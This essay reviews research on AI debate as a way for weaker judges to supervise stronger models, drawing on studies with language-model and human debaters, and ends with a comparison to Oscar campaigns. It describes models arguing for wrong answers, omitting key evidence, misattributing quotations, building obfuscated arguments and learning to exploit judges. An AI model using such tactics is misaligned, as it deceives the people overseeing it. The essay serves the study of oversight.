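Most remedies for biased model judges are meant to make the judge less sensitive to persuasion. Another approach is to add a second advocate, who wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. British and American courts have long worked this way, and since 2018 AI researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. If debate works, persuasive skill can help the judge, because a more skilful advocate is also better at showing why a false claim is wrong.

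### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by pointing out flaws in what the other says. After training, a user can skip the debate and just read the answer.

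The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent could expose a dishonest agent's lies. In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each agent picks the objection it considers strongest and the debate follows that single line of argument, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

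Debate can let a judge settle a claim by checking only a small part of it. Suppose an agent misstates how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but can require the agent to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The agent then divides that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

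Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes many problems the judge could never work through alone. They call this an analogy because real judges make mistakes and real agents don't play perfectly.

Debate also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Two agents can't usefully argue about a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin. In the paper's small experiment, the agents disagreed about which digit a handwritten image showed. The evidence was the image's pixels, which the agents could choose to reveal but couldn't alter. Debate raised the accuracy of the judge, a program that saw only six pixels, from 59.4% to 88.9%.

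### How an opponent exposes a false claim

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models on QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of a model read a science fiction story, and one argued for the right answer to a question while the other argued for a wrong one. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations matched the text exactly.

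One question asked what part a girl called Teena plays in the first two chapters. The right answer was that she goes on a hike with her friend Eddie to look for uranium, and they find none but have lunch together. The wrong answer was that Eddie taught her about isotopes on the hike. The debater defending it quoted Eddie's explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. Eddie does say this, but at dinner, after the hike, so checking the quote's wording could not have revealed the error.

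The opponent pointed this out and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. The first debater replied that Teena's learning went on throughout the story, but this did not show that the lesson took place on the hike. The judge ended up 85% confident in the right answer.

A single adviser would probably have got away with it. In another session, the question was why nobody in a town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The correct answer was that he was a visitor from another star, which a line in the story strongly implied. The only adviser was assigned to argue the wrong answer, that Gorka was using a false name, and left that line out. The judge asked sensible questions, including whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, but leaned slightly towards the wrong answer. The adviser controlled what the judge saw, as a studio does when it chooses clips. An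 opponent could have quoted the missing line.

### Two debaters against one adviser

Khan and colleagues ran this comparison on a larger scale. They assigned the single adviser the right answer in about half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest, without telling the judge which. Judges read up to 900 words in both arrangements. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive version. The main test with people used 21 judges and 47 questions.

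| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | At least 89% (expected) | 92.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The first human figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, and the last is an estimate based on an earlier study, so comparisons with either are rough. The difference between debate and a single adviser is more reliable, because the same people judged both.

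The researchers then varied how persuasive the models were, for example by changing how many versions of each argument they chose from. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, but more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. In a debate between copies of one model, both sides gain from better arguments, but the side with the right answer gains more, presumably because the story offers it better evidence. With a single adviser, choosing among versions helped more when the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending the truth, so they had more room to improve at defending falsehoods.

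When two copies of a model debate, they are equally persuasive, so the merit of their answers can decide the result. An accuracy of 76% means that having the right answer gave a debater an advantage of about 200 points under Chatbot Arena's rating formula.

When debaters are unequal, the advantage of being right can disappear. In a tournament between different models, Claude 2.1, which could revise its arguments after criticism, debated a version of GPT-3.5 that could not. Each argued for the right answer half the time. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude won 86.5% of the debates. Even if it won every debate in which it was right, it would have had to win 73% of the others to reach that figure.

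A judge's accuracy also depends on how the debaters persuade. A model judge that saw only the debaters' quotations was more accurate than one that also read their arguments, and a judge that saw arguments without the quotation system was less accurate still. So the arguments helped the wrong side, and much of the debaters' useful skill lay in choosing evidence. People may get more out of the arguments than models do, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

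Poor choice of evidence was also the most common fault when people misjudged a debate, appearing in 67% of those cases. One debate was about a story in which two aliens, the narrator and Paul, meet in Tangier. The debater with the wrong answer attributed the narrator's words to Paul. The opponent objected twice but kept repeating Paul's reply without the preceding question, which would have shown who was speaking. The judge slightly favoured the wrong answer. A more skilful debater would probably have won, which supports the idea that debate should work better as models improve.

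### Human debaters

Skilled human debaters had already been tested in the same way. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 12 members of New York University's debate team, along with researchers and another student, for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single human adviser. The debates were about a third shorter than the questioning sessions. Advisers who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

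With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate made no clear difference, as judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them wrongly but only 74% when it advised them correctly, perhaps because spotting a clumsy lie showed them which answer was right. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and picked its best arguments, which may be why they found a benefit from debate between models.

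The human result is less certain than Khan and colleagues' because the researchers added the single adviser partway through, when the group of participants was also changing, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Both studies also compared debate with an adviser who is wrong half the time, which favours debate because an ordinary chatbot is much more reliable on most questions. A more demanding comparison gives the judge a separate case for each answer but no rebuttals. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human oversight that reviews earlier experiments, researchers who tried this found it the strongest alternative to debate that they tested. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from letting the judge hear both sides, even without rebuttals.

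### Questions without a hidden text

In these reading experiments the judge lacks the story, so almost any honest quotation is useful. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, using only models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine tasks. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone. But judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

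Debate helped little or not at all on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-3.5 became more accurate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, became less accurate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. More persuasive debaters again led to better verdicts, but the effect was weaker than Khan and colleagues found.

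In a more realistic version, the advocate chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 84% of the text questions without a hidden article, so a judge who always agreed would be right 84% of the time. With a single advocate, the model judges were about as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Catching more wrong answers may be worth those extra rejections in training, because a model earns reward for every mistake the judge misses.

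Debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), as summarized by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. This fits the results of Kenton and colleagues. A judge who already knows as much as the debaters learns little from them but can still be misled.

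### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike the judges of the science fiction stories, people judging contested subjects usually have a reason to favour one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after sessions with a single adviser. The advisers tended to strengthen people's confidence whether or not they were right.

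Carro and colleagues asked people about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, testing a general belief related to each, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed. These judges had no special knowledge, and the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they had a session with a single adviser, which was not a significant change.

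More than half of the gain among people who read debates could have come from guessing. They started below 50%, so if the debates had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. When the researchers asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Weighted votes among several people gave the best result, 65.3%, up from 45.8%.

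When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The same study also let model judges discuss the debates. In panels of copies of a single model, minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minority judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident, so the wrong position seems to have been more persuasive. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. Another study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), tests whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges, even when the question has a known answer.

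### When nobody can find the flaw

A debater can also win by making a false argument too complicated to refute, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, when they had people debate tricky physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that had to contain a mistake, but the opponent couldn't say where, and the judge had no good way to tell it from a long argument that was sound. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their reading debates, where short quotations could usually settle the question.

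Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. The prover must then pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and one is false but nobody can tell which. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. To defend the argument, the prover must show that a particular estimate is too low.

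The same arithmetic could defeat a sound argument if nobody can be more than 99% sure of each step. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only when the conclusion is stable, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change it. Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but the debate may fail to establish true ones. That is safer than accepting falsehoods, but it could make the method useless for long chains of delicate reasoning.

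In principle, a judge needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of size s can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with a million components, that is about 23 bits. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show that a human judge could safely read so little.

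Theories of debate describe models that have learned to debate well, but most experiments used models that had only been told to debate, not trained to. Training has produced some encouraging results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had practised against copies of themselves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposed a solution, another criticised it and the first replied before a model judge gave its verdict. Models trained this way exploited the judge's mistakes less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as the judge raised accuracy in mathematics and also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

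Honest debaters can cause other kinds of harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that they might follow every rule of the debate and still disclose information they should have kept private.

### Why rival awards campaigns are not debates

Michael and colleagues compare debate with adversarial trials, in which each side's lawyer tries to win and the court hears both. Critics of such trials complain that the result depends on the lawyers' skill, and that American prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than the defence. AI developers can avoid much of this problem by having two copies of the same model debate each other, which is not an option for film studios campaigning for awards.

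Rival campaigns rarely answer each other. In 1999 Miramax promoted *Shakespeare in Love* with invitations and DreamWorks promoted *Saving Private Ryan* with advertisements, and a voter might see far more of one campaign than the other. At best, such a contest resembles the experiment in which the judge reads two separate cases without rebuttals, but in that experiment the researchers made sure the judge read both.

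The Academy's rules against publicly disparaging a film or asking members to vote against it also discourage rebuttal. The rules are understandable, because the target of a private attack, such as the one DreamWorks alleged in 1999, cannot reply to the people who heard it. In a debate, DreamWorks could have pointed to later scenes to answer the claim that only the opening of *Saving Private Ryan* was remarkable.

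Oscar campaigns also have unequal budgets. Khan and colleagues gave each debater the same number of words, partly because their model judges favoured longer arguments. The closest equivalent for the Oscars would be a spending limit, which the Academy doesn't impose.

Even with equal budgets and a right of reply, awards campaigners would have no text to quote that settles which film should win. A debate could help voters judge some factual disputes, such as whether *The Hurricane* told Rubin Carter's life accurately. But a voter who knew every relevant fact about *Shakespeare in Love* and *Saving Private Ryan* would still have to decide whether a very good comedy deserves the prize more than a very good war film.
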